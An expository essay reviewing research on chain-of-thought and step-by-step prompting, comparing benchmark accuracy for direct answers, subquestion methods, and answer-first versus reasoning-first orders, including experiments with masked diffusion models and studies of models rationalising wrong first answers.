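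Reasoning toward a fixed conclusion can also be worth reading. Another commenter on gRR's post pointed out that a mathematical proof is no less valid because its author set out to prove the theorem. With arguments weaker than a proof, a reader who knows what the author was trying to show can learn from a failure to show it. When GPT-3 wrote that f(3) is 9 and therefore f(f(3)) is 27, the explanation didn't support the answer, and a careful reader could have taken that as a sign the answer was wrong.

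In *We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think*, from October 2007, Yudkowsky anticipated the idea of adopting a belief first and rejecting it later if it can't be justified. He answered that this rarely happens, because an idea that has got into someone's head will probably stay there. His main evidence was a passage by the psychologists Griffin and Tversky, who had asked 24 colleagues choosing between job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average the colleagues were only 66% confident in their prediction, but just one of them took the job that had seemed less likely. The sample is small and concerns job choices rather than the correction of factual mistakes. Griffin and Tversky's paper also mentions situations in which people are overconfident when they predict their own behaviour.

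With this answer, the argument depends on both logic and how often people revise a first conclusion. Researchers can measure how often language models do this.

*Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* describes two ways an early proposal can harm a group's discussion. The psychologist Norman Maier observed that people become emotionally attached to solutions they have suggested. The discussion also turns to the merits of those solutions, so better ones never come up. Maier's remedy was to forbid proposals until the group had discussed the problem as thoroughly as possible. A language model may not become attached to its answers, but the second effect doesn't require emotion. Once a candidate answer is in the context, the model is likely to continue with text about that answer. "Let's consider each of these answer choices" works a little like Maier's rule, except that it introduces all the candidates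 at once.

### Order on the page and order of computation

Asking for the verdict last guarantees only that the model writes it last. If p(a | q, r), the probability of an answer given the question and the reasoning, is the same for every chain of thought the model is likely to write, the reasoning has no influence on the answer. This is internal pre-commitment, and the output looks just as it would if the model had reasoned from evidence to conclusion. Yudkowsky describes something similar in people. He thought that once he could guess what his answer would be, he had probably already decided, and that most people reach this point within half a second of hearing a question.

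A partial version is also possible, in which the model leans towards an answer from the start and this affects which steps it writes. The verdict still depends on the chain, but the chain is a biased selection of steps, like the clever arguer's list of signs.

Conversely, an answer can come first on the page but be settled late. Ordinary language models can't do this within their visible output, but masked diffusion models can. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, guesses all of them at once, and fills in the ones it is most confident about first. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked one such model, LLaDA, to put its answer before its reasoning. It fixed the answer after about 10 of 256 steps for simple sums, about 63 for formulas that mixed addition and multiplication, and about 203 for the hardest formulas, although it got almost all of those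 wrong.

*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that diffusion models can also commit too early, making a final answer permanent while the reasoning that precedes it in the text is still unresolved. Yudkowsky's argument depends on when the model settles on the answer, and the order of the text is only a rough guide to that.

### What experiments would have to find

If the argument holds for language models, process prompts should beat direct answering on questions that need several steps, and the advantage should shrink on questions a single pass can handle. Benchmarks can test this, but a positive result would support only the claim about accuracy.

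An experimenter can also ask one model the same questions twice, once with the answer before the explanation and once after it, with any hidden reasoning switched off. Answer-first output should be about as accurate as direct answering, because the explanation comes too late to help. To show rationalisation as well, the experimenter would have to let the model answer again and find that it tends to keep its wrong answers. The fairest comparison is with the same model checking the same answers presented as someone else's. If it corrects its own answers just as readily, an early verdict does little lasting damage.

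If an experimenter plants a wrong answer, the model should produce arguments for it that it wouldn't otherwise have made. Altering the reasoning is a more direct test. If a chain of thought merely justifies a verdict the model has already settled on, the experimenter should be able to cut the chain short or insert a mistake and still get the same verdict. If the verdict changes, the chain was helping to produce it.

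Factored decomposition should partly prevent an early verdict from biasing later reasoning, because the model answers each subquestion without seeing the original question. Its final answers should then depend more closely on its answers to the subquestions. This could make the reasoning more faithful without making it more accurate, because the model also loses context it might need.

To show that an early verdict spoils the reasoning after it, researchers would have to use probes to find the verdict in the model's activations before the reasoning begins, then show that the reasoning seldom overturns it. In studies of forecasts and open questions, where the truth may not be known yet, a model that was rationalising would predictably grow more confident in whatever it already favoured, however the evidence turned out.

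## Benchmark comparisons of step-by-step and subquestion prompts

Kojima and colleagues ran the kind of test that Reynolds and McDonell had left for future work, giving the same models 12 sets of questions with and without "Let's think step by step". Most of their results come from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% with the prompt. On GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school math problems that many later studies also use, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Google's PaLM gained less on MultiArith (25.5% to 66.1%) and about the same on GSM8K (12.5% to 43.0%). Small models gained little or nothing.

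They also tried other openings on MultiArith. The one from the 2021 paper, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", reached 72.2% accuracy. That prompt had once produced 27 instead of 81, but it did well on average with a newer model. "Let's think" reached 57.5%. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly less than no phrase at all, which shows that adding arbitrary words to the prompt isn't enough to improve accuracy.

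Worked examples raised MultiArith accuracy much more when they included the steps. Eight solved problems that showed only the answers raised it to 33.8%, while the same eight with steps raised it to 93.0%. Wei and colleagues had introduced the method of including steps in the examples earlier in 2022.

The results on other tasks were more mixed. Kojima and colleagues ran most tests twice, once with a final cue suited to the type of answer and once with a plain "The answer is". Some of the scores depend heavily on that cue:

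| Task | Direct, suited cue | Step by step, suited cue | Direct, "The answer is" | Step by step, "The answer is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% | 22.7% | 79.3% |
| AddSub (simple sums) | 72.2% | 69.6% | 77.0% | 74.7% |
| Coin Flip (is the coin still heads up?) | 12.8% | 91.4% | 53.8% | 87.8% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 12.7% | 54.8% | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 68.8% | 64.6% | 72.6% | 64.0% |

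StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so random guessing would get about half of them right. The 12.7% score for direct answering is therefore too low to reflect the model's ability. Presumably the scoring software could find no yes or no in most of the replies. With the plain cue, direct answering scored 54.3% and the advantage of reasoning disappeared. On Coin Flip, reasoning had a real advantage, but it appeared more than twice as large with the suited cue as with the plain one.

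Step-by-step prompting hurt performance on CommonsenseQA. One question was where you would probably find a well-used toy car. Answering directly, the model correctly chose "child's room". When prompted to reason step by step, it wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room, that a child's room is likely to be in a house, and that the answer was therefore "house". Each step is reasonable, but the correct answer was the more specific place.

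### Four ways to ask subquestions

"Let's think step by step" leaves the choice of steps to the model. Several methods from 2022 specify what kind of steps it should write.

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) introduced *self-ask*, in which the model writes and answers its own follow-up questions before giving a final answer. Worked examples in the prompt show the format. To find who was president of the United States when superconductivity was discovered, the model first writes and answers the question of when that was (1911), then who was president in 1911 (William Howard Taft). On Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step questions that Press and colleagues wrote, GPT-3 scored 17.6% when it answered directly, 46.4% with a chain of thought and 57.6% with self-ask. On two larger sets of questions, self-ask was only slightly better than a chain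 of thought.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes *least-to-most prompting*, in which the model lists easier subproblems in response to one prompt and then solves them in order. Each answer stays in the context for the next subproblem, and the model solves the original problem last. One task in the paper is to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The model first solves "think, machine", which gives "ke", and then only has to add "g".

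For lists of 12 words, least-to-most prompting scored 74.0%, compared with 31.8% for a chain of thought that built each answer from scratch. Because the least-to-most prompt was longer, Zhou and colleagues also tested the chain-of-thought prompt with eight examples instead of two, which raised its score to 38.4%.

The most striking result for least-to-most prompting is on SCAN, which tests whether a model can translate a command such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. On commands longer than those in the benchmark's training set, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.2%. Both prompts contained the same 14 examples of how to translate commands, but the least-to-most method had eight more that showed how to split them. So a person had already worked out how to split such commands, and the model only had to follow the pattern.

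Ordinary problems are harder to split, and least-to-most prompting had only a small advantage on them. It scored 62.4% on GSM8K, against 60.9% for step-by-step prompting. It did six points better on problems that take at least five steps but two points worse on those that take two, which fits the idea that splitting a small problem has drawbacks and little benefit. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all of the GSM8K problems it had failed once a person supplied the right subproblems. They acknowledge that splitting a problem that well nearly amounts to solving it.

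*Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) describes a prompting method that replaces a forced choice with an open question. In one example, a text says that John invited Mark to watch Jurassic Park at the theater. The usual prompt would give the model the claim "John went to the park" and require the answer "True" or "False". Here, one prompt has the model turn the claim into a question, such as "Where did John go?", and a second has it answer that question from the text. The software repeats this with three to six pairs of prompts and combines the results, adjusting for prompts that tend to produce the same mistakes.

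Changing only the prompt format raised the average accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from 41.7% to 71.5% on three language-understanding tasks. Across several open models, the full method beat ordinary prompts containing three solved examples by an average of 10.2 points. The gains were smaller when the model had to rely on memorised facts instead of a text in the prompt.

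These results support Reynolds and McDonell's suspicion that test formats had hidden some of GPT-3's knowledge. They are weaker evidence that models need room to reason, since answering an open question with "theater" takes no more room than answering "False". Arora and colleagues point to the training text, a sample of which contained about a thousand times as many open questions as instructions to output "True or False". Part of the problem was also a bias towards certain answers. Statistically correcting for this bias, without changing the question, achieved about 60% and 70% of the gain from open questions on two of the three tasks.

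*Maieutic prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), named after Socrates' method of questioning, makes the model argue for both possible answers. Given a claim such as "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", the model completes both "True, because" and "False, because". For "False" it might write that Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek. The method then checks whether the model calls this explanation true and its negation false. If the model is inconsistent, it has to argue for and against the explanation too. This can continue for two levels and produce up to 18 statements.

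Each statement *E* that passes the check receives a weight,

w = (P(true | E) − P(true | not E)) / (P(true | E) + P(true | not E)),

where P(true | E) is the probability that the model calls *E* true. If that probability is 0.9 for a statement and 0.1 for its negation, the weight is 0.8. If it is 0.9 and 0.8, the weight is only about 0.06, because a model that accepts a statement and its opposite has no real opinion. A separate, smaller model judges which statements support or contradict each other. Finally, a solver labels every statement, including the original claim, as true or false in the way that satisfies the greatest total weight of these constraints.

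On CREAK, a set of true-or-false claims, GPT-3 scored 60.3% with a standard prompt, 64.8% with a chain of thought and 85.2% with maieutic prompting. The best competing prompt reached 75.4%. The prompt can't be credited with the whole gain, because the method also adds a second model and a solver. Still, the result complicates the warning about premature verdicts, since the model writes every explanation after a verdict, to defend it. One-sided arguments can evidently be useful if the model argues for both verdicts and something else weighs the arguments.

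### Mathematics, logic and everything else

Most of the early successes were in mathematics, so it was unclear how well they would extend to other tasks. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between answering with a chain of thought and answering directly. A chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as following a series of coin flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

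"To CoT or Not to CoT?" also tested 14 models on 20 datasets, with results similar to those in its survey of earlier papers. Step-by-step prompts raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but made little or no difference on most tests of common sense, reading comprehension and language understanding. On MMLU, an exam that covers dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

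About a third of the comparisons on knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning showed a statistically significant improvement. Nearly half of these were on MMLU and its harder successor, where mathematical questions accounted for most of the gain. On StrategyQA, which was designed to reward splitting a question into steps, 10 of the 14 models improved, although Kojima and colleagues had found no improvement there once the format was right. MuSiQue, which also requires several facts per question, showed no overall improvement.

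Sprague and colleagues then tested which part of the process helps. For problems in mathematics and logic, they had the model write a formal plan, such as a short computer program, and then either answer directly, work through the plan step by step, or pass it to software to carry out. The plan alone didn't account for most of the gain over direct answering. The model usually also had to work through the plan in writing, and having software do it worked better still. GPT-3 failed on the SAT analogy in a similar way. Its four-step plan was sensible, but it went wrong when it applied the plan to the options.

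These results agree with the theory that written steps help when a problem needs more intermediate results than one pass can produce. Common-sense questions may also involve several steps, but Sprague and colleagues point out that those steps are usually easy.

### Direct answers that contain reasoning

A gain depends as much on the score for direct answering as on the score for reasoning, and newer models often reason when a prompt asks for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from doing this. (Sprague and colleagues did check that their direct prompts produced an early answer.)

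Experimenters tested 29 open models with two kinds of direct answer. For the *requested* answer, the prompt told the model to give only its final answer, without any working. For the *forced* answer, the experimenters wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens. On GSM8K, 43% of the requested answers were longer than 16 tokens, and about 63% of those contained at least one real step of reasoning. Even when the prompt forbade working under any circumstances, about a third of the answers were still that long.

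Their most accurate model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model they ran with its reasoning mode off. On the competition problems of MATH-500, a chain of thought improved on its requested answers by 2.7 points and on its forced answers by 16.0. The smaller figure understates how much this model benefits from written reasoning, because it had already done the reasoning in most of its requested "direct" answers.

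The same problem affects claims about which models benefit most. When Ariel and colleagues switched from requested to forced answers, about one in five pairs of models swapped order. Kojima and colleagues had reported that larger models gain more. On MATH-500, this held for seven of eight model series with requested answers, but for only four with forced answers.

Adding examples can also affect the baseline. Five solved examples that showed only answers seemed to lower GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points when answers were requested and to raise it by 2.9 points when they were forced. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning without being asked, with the share of long answers falling from 44% to 4%.

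Forcing an answer makes the comparison less sensitive to wording. Across six versions of the request, average accuracy with forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%. Forcing is still an imperfect control, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change its behaviour in other ways.

### The same number of tokens

A chain of thought also uses more tokens than a direct answer. The simplest way to use extra tokens is *self-consistency*, in which the model reasons about the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared this baseline with six other, more elaborate strategies, including least-to-most prompting. Self-consistency often did better when it had a comparable token budget.

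That study used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no margins of error. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) therefore repeated the comparison more carefully with seven methods, using Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. Mirzaei counted every token each method generated and compared the method with self-consistency, which asks the same question repeatedly, using the same number of tokens. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than self-consistency, and ten results were reliably worse.

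All ten came from methods in which the model inspects its own output. Plan-and-Solve, which tells the model to write a plan first and is the closest of the seven to the 2021 prompts, performed about as well as repeated sampling. At 7 billion parameters, methods that made the model criticise and rewrite its answer were still 3.6 to 10.1 points worse. Reflexion has a model check its own answer and try again if it finds a mistake, but the smallest model marked its answer correct on every question and so never tried again.

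These results suggest that, at least for small models on mathematics, spending tokens on more attempts at ordinary reasoning works better than spending them on a more elaborate process. Self-consistency still relies on written steps, since it takes a majority vote over several chains of thought. Majority voting needs answers that software can easily compare, such as numbers, so it may be less useful for open questions.

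Another difficulty is that extra tokens may help even when they mean nothing. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites measurements in which 300 tokens of counting raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. In an earlier experiment mentioned in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), accuracy fell when dots replaced the chain of thought, so whether meaningless tokens help probably depends on the model.

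A process prompt may score higher because the written steps produced the verdict, or because the model used the extra forward passes for a computation that its text doesn't describe. Matching the number of tokens makes the accuracy comparison fairer, but it doesn't show which of these happened.

### Process prompts for models that already reason

Models trained to reason are more accurate when they do. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) tested small models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, both with and without reasoning. One of them scored 83.8% on MATH-500 with reasoning and 68.6% without. These results don't show whether a prompt can improve on the reasoning that such a model already does.

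Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt was already helping less in models trained on many worked solutions. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, giving them either the problem alone or the problem plus the phrase. The phrase raised the score of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. In one example without it, Llama began with a wrong answer, reached the right number while explaining, and then went back to the wrong one. Qwen2.5 and Mathstral, which usually wrote out steps without being asked, each gained only 2.3 points.

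Mathstral scored 83.8% with just the problem and no more than 74.2% with worked examples written by people, perhaps because it had to imitate an unfamiliar style. The paper describes a similar loss for Qwen2.5, but much of that loss depends on how the software extracts the answer. With one worked example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when the software searched for the benchmark's own answer format, and 86.9% when the model was given a second prompt to state its final number.

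*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested step-by-step prompts on ordinary and reasoning models by putting difficult science questions to each model many times. When told to think step by step, ordinary models improved a little on average, but their answers varied more, and they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained about three points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about three, while their responses took 20% to 80% longer.

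More specific instructions haven't done better in other tests. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tests a chemistry model on 5,000 reactions at three stages of its training. At each stage, it compares the model's default behaviour with its behaviour when told to commit to an answer, to consider alternatives, or to think more. None of the nine combinations of stage and instruction significantly improved accuracy, and six significantly reduced it, though never by much more than one point. "Consider alternatives" is close to Reynolds and McDonell's advice, but this model had already learned its own way of working, and pushing it towards either commitment or further thought slightly reduced its accuracy.

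The clearest test of subquestions on recent models is *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, by Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They took 1,433 questions that require several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, and checked by hand that each had a correct set of subquestions. Nine models answered each question in three ways: directly, with all the subquestions in one prompt, and with each subquestion in a separate prompt, which is called factored decomposition. The table gives direct accuracy on two of the six datasets and how many percentage points it changed with subquestions.

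| Model | Bamboogle, direct | One prompt | Separate prompts | MuSiQue, direct | One prompt | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | +18.5 | +26.7 | 9.2% | +7.0 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5% | +26.8 | +22.8 | 24.5% | +9.6 | +6.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6% | +3.2 | +2.4 | 53.9% | +0.4 | −7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | +1.6 | +1.5 | 47.5% | +5.0 | −2.0 |

The gains are large for the smaller models, although the prompt with all the subquestions also contained a few solved examples, which may have helped. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, putting the subquestions in one prompt raised accuracy about as often as it lowered it. Putting them in separate prompts lowered accuracy in 16 of 18 cases.

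GPT-5.1 gained almost nothing on MuSiQue even though it got nearly half of the questions wrong, so high scores can't fully explain small gains. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that such models have already learned to follow the necessary chain of questions internally. GPT-5.1 also had its reasoning switched on, so its "direct" answer could come after a long hidden chain of thought. A likely cause of the losses is that a model answering an isolated subquestion can't use the rest of the question to notice a mistake. Bad planning can't explain them, because the subquestions were correct.

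*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) lists poorly framed subquestions as one way reasoning can go wrong when a model has to infer hidden rules from examples.

Process prompts are still useful with small models. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for RAG in Small Language Models* (2026) found decomposition highly effective on two small models that answered questions from retrieved documents. For one of them, Google's Gemma, a prompt that set an expert role and a general goal, somewhat like the expert generator of 2021, did especially well. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that the recommended mathematics prompt from the developers of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, still includes "Please reason step by step".

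However, prompting cannot always replace training. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B gave worse conversational replies when prompted to plan first, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained to think outperformed it.

Madhwal and colleagues found that subquestions could also help detect errors by the strongest models they tested. When a model's direct answer disagreed with the answer it reached through subquestions, the direct answer was often wrong. They had the models reply "I don't know" in these cases, which caught errors better than standard ways of measuring a model's uncertainty.

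## Experiments that put the answer before or after the reasoning

A process prompt makes the model write more tokens, write out intermediate results, and give its verdict later. Comparisons with direct answering can't separate the effects of these changes, because a direct answer includes no reasoning. A sharper test keeps the reasoning and changes only whether the verdict comes before or after it. If the reasoning helps to produce the verdict, it should help much less when it comes after the verdict.

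### The same worked examples in a different order

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made chains of thought popular, includes an early control experiment of this kind. The researchers gave models eight solved problems with the steps written out, then a new problem to solve in the same style. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. On single-step problems, it helped little or slightly reduced accuracy.

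To test whether the worked steps only reminded the model of relevant knowledge, Wei and colleagues moved the steps in each example to after the answer. The prompt still contained essentially the same text, but the model learned to answer first and explain afterwards. The table gives the accuracy of LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

| Task | Examples without reasoning | Reasoning after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
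|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| MAWPS (easier math problems) | 43.2% | 43.6% | 57.9% |
| Sports (is this sentence plausible?) | 59.5% | 63.0% | 85.8% |
| Coin flips | 49.0% | 50.2% | 99.6% |
| Joining last letters | 5.8% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

Reasoning that came after the answer barely helped, as the earlier argument from probabilities predicts. The table shows that seeing worked steps in the examples hardly improved the model's first answer either, though it could have.

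In another control, LaMDA wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning before its answer, and scored 6.4% on GSM8K. So delaying the answer wasn't enough for this model, which needed to write meaningful steps before answering.

That is better evidence than the chains of thought themselves. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains from cases where LaMDA answered correctly, and found that all but two were valid. But LaMDA could have written a valid chain and still reached its answer some other way. The reversed examples make this unlikely for the tasks in the table, because LaMDA mostly lost its advantage without reasoning steps before the answer.

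### Defending a wrong first answer

The control experiment measures only whether the answer is right. Reynolds and McDonell also claimed that a premature verdict corrupts the reasoning after it. Testing that claim requires examining the explanations.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that they expected to be too hard for a single forward pass. There were 500 each on whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given university, and whether a series of one-way flights connects two cities. ChatGPT began its reply with "yes" or "no" 98% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 96% of the time. ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 83%, and whenever they were wrong, they went on to justify their answer.

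GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a new conversation, it correctly replied that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Zhang and colleagues checked all the wrong answers this way. On average, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The rate depended heavily on the topic. ChatGPT recognised 97% of its invented flights as false, but only 37% of its false factors.

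The models often supported a wrong answer with claims that they could identify elsewhere as false. Zhang and colleagues call this *hallucination snowballing*, and it is the clearest early evidence of rationalisation in a language model's explanations.

Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that leaned towards the other answer could do extremely badly, and the 83% figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4 was wrong about hard questions in general. The new conversation also changed two things, because it removed the wrong verdict and asked a narrower question. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 is easier than deciding whether 9677 is prime. The reply that exposed a false claim was always "no", so a model that tends to say no would seem better at spotting false claims than it is. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 did say yes to the true part of a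 false claim about a senator.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions reduced the error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, but snowballing continued. GPT-4 made 58 mistakes with this prompt, and in 55 of them it relied on a claim that it rejected when asked separately. In one attempt, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city that had only two, then chose the one that didn't exist. An early false step can evidently lead to further errors, as an early false verdict can. Putting the verdict last keeps the model from defending a verdict it has already given, but it might still defend false claims in its reasoning.

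Zhang and colleagues also saw GPT-4 admit its first mistake and revise its answer in a limited number of cases. So the claim that models only rationalise their first answer is too strong, even for 2023 models.

### Small differences on multiple-choice tests

A year later, many chatbots were answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. In *Order Matters in Hallucination*, Xie (2024) noticed that Claude got this right when simply asked but wrong when told to answer before giving its reasons. Xie then tried both orders with four models on four multiple-choice tests, adding one sentence to each question to tell the model whether to give its answer or its reasons first.

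The differences were mostly small, and neither order was consistently better. Reasoning first raised the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B by 2 to 6 percentage points on MMLU, where a chain of thought helps mostly with mathematics. Answering first raised the scores of three of the four models very slightly on LogiQA, a test of deductive reasoning, and by 1 to 3 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

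Claude's answers to two TruthfulQA questions show how either order can go wrong. When it answered first, Claude denied that Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, then argued that Wole Soyinka, the Nigerian writer who won the 1986 prize for literature, had won as an individual and not for his country. This is the kind of rationalisation Yudkowsky described, because Claude explained away contrary evidence that it had raised itself. The other question was when you should watch out for vampires. When it answered first, Claude chose the option that vampires aren't real. When it reasoned first, it noted that vampires are fictional but went through the folklore anyway and ended up recommending caution at night.

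The two orders can have similar average scores but still give different answers to many questions. They led to the same answer on between 66% and 90% of questions, depending on the model and the test. Some of that disagreement may be ordinary randomness, which can't be ruled out because Xie didn't report how often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is run twice.

Xie also gave each model both of its replies and asked for a final answer. When the two replies disagreed, the final answer was usually right more often than the answer from either order alone, though it was still wrong about half the time. Apparently, a model that has argued for a wrong answer can sometimes abandon it when shown the alternative.

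### Models that can fill in the answer last

The order matters far more for arithmetic with several steps. Yu and colleagues compared masked diffusion models with an ordinary model, asking for the answer either before or after the reasoning on GSM8K, MATH-500, and a benchmark of their own. In each problem of that benchmark, the model must find three or four numbers hidden in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and combine them with a formula such as (X + Y) × Z.

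The ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 91.8% of these problems right when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first. The diffusion model LLaDA went from 69.0% to 57.3%. Across all three tests, the paper's summary puts the loss at up to 67% of the original accuracy for Qwen and at most 14% for LLaDA. (The scores just given work out at 68% and 17%.)

This comparison isolates the effect of committing to an answer early better than the earlier ones do. An instruction to answer first might hurt performance just because the format is unusual or the instruction is distracting. But both models received that instruction and put the answer at the top. Qwen had to fix its answer before writing any reasoning, whereas LLaDA could leave the answer blank until it had filled in some of the reasoning below. If the format were the problem, LLaDA's performance should have dropped about as much as Qwen's.

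But Qwen and LLaDA also differ in their training, and a further test by Yu and colleagues suggests that this matters. They made LLaDA fill in its blanks strictly from left to right, so that it too had to commit to an answer early. Its answer-first accuracy dropped from 57.3% to 47.2%, still much higher than Qwen's under the same constraint. Its reasoning-first accuracy also fell, from 69.0% to 64.0%, so the gap between the two orders grew only from about 12 points to about 17, far below Qwen's 62.

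The benchmark's easier problems support the same conclusion. About 63% of the problems involve only adding and subtracting, and on those LLaDA fixed its answer within the first 13 of 256 steps whether or not it was free to wait. Much of its accuracy came from these problems, so putting off the answer can't explain all of its resistance.

Dream is another diffusion model, which its developers converted from an ordinary language model. Its GSM8K score fell by about 46% when it had to answer first. Being able to answer late evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will benefit from it.

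*Answer First, Reason Later* (August 2026) describes a cleaner experiment, which keeps the model and the question the same and changes only when the answer becomes final. The experimenters turned 640 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and reserved a single blank for the letter of the answer, after the space for reasoning. In one condition, they kept the model from filling that blank until about halfway through its run. In the comparison condition, they instead held back one reasoning token that the model would otherwise have fixed at almost the same moment as the answer.

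| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Holding back the answer raised accuracy in all three models by 2.2 to 13.9 points more than holding back the other token. This is the best causal evidence that fixing an answer early can reduce accuracy. The effect is small for the two LLaDA models, and it is unclear why the third model, Dream, did so badly to begin with.

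The same study found that delaying the answer doesn't always improve accuracy. On ordinary free-form solutions, the experimenters restricted LLaDA-8B to fixing tokens near the leftmost remaining blank, which forced it to finish most of the reasoning before the answer. This raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 9.3 points with 256 tokens of space and by 0.4 points with 1,024. Without the restriction, LLaDA tended to fix an answer first when space was short, then fill the remaining blanks around it. Tightening or loosening the restriction changed when the answer became final, but accuracy didn't rise steadily with the delay. On two programming tests, where the answer is the whole program, the restriction made no clear difference.

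Oddly, adding the process prompt "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K made LLaDA-8B more likely to settle on its answer before generating most of the reasoning printed above it. The share of such responses rose from 15.9% to 24.5%, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points. With the restriction in place, the phrase did no measurable harm.

### Checking a candidate answer first

In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) found that starting the model off with a made-up answer raised accuracy, which is surprising if premature answers are so harmful.

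For mathematics problems, the prompt suggests 1 as the answer to every problem, adds that this is "possibly wrong", and asks the model to check it before solving the problem step by step. The model's reply is made to begin with "If the answer 1 is correct," so that it starts on the check right away. For multiple-choice questions, the suggested answer is an option picked at random.

Compared with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 61.6% to 74.5% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 90.9% to 95.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version. All six models given the two mathematics tests improved on both. The gains were smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The largest Qwen model went from 49.5% to 50.5%, a difference of two questions.

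Wu and Yao illustrate the idea with a puzzle similar to the pen puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball is 10 cents. To check the suggested answer of 1, the model has to suppose that the ball costs $1, which makes the bat $2 and the total $3. This total is wrong, but the model has now written down both conditions and how they fit together, which makes it harder to overlook either one when working out the correct answer of 5 cents.

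The two sets of results are consistent because the experiments score different answers. The answer-first experiments score the model's first answer, so nothing it writes afterwards can affect accuracy. With verify-first prompts, the scored answer is the last one, which comes after both the check and the solution. The suggested answer is an input to the reasoning, much like the first guess in the earlier example of guessing and checking.

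The suggestion also differs from a verdict in that the model didn't write it, the prompt describes it as doubtful, and "1" is easy to refute for most problems. Wu and Yao found that it made little difference whether they suggested 1 or 2025, but suggesting the true answer helped a great deal. They didn't try presenting the same wrong answer as settled, which would show how much the words "possibly wrong" matter. Experiments with planted answers come closer to doing that.

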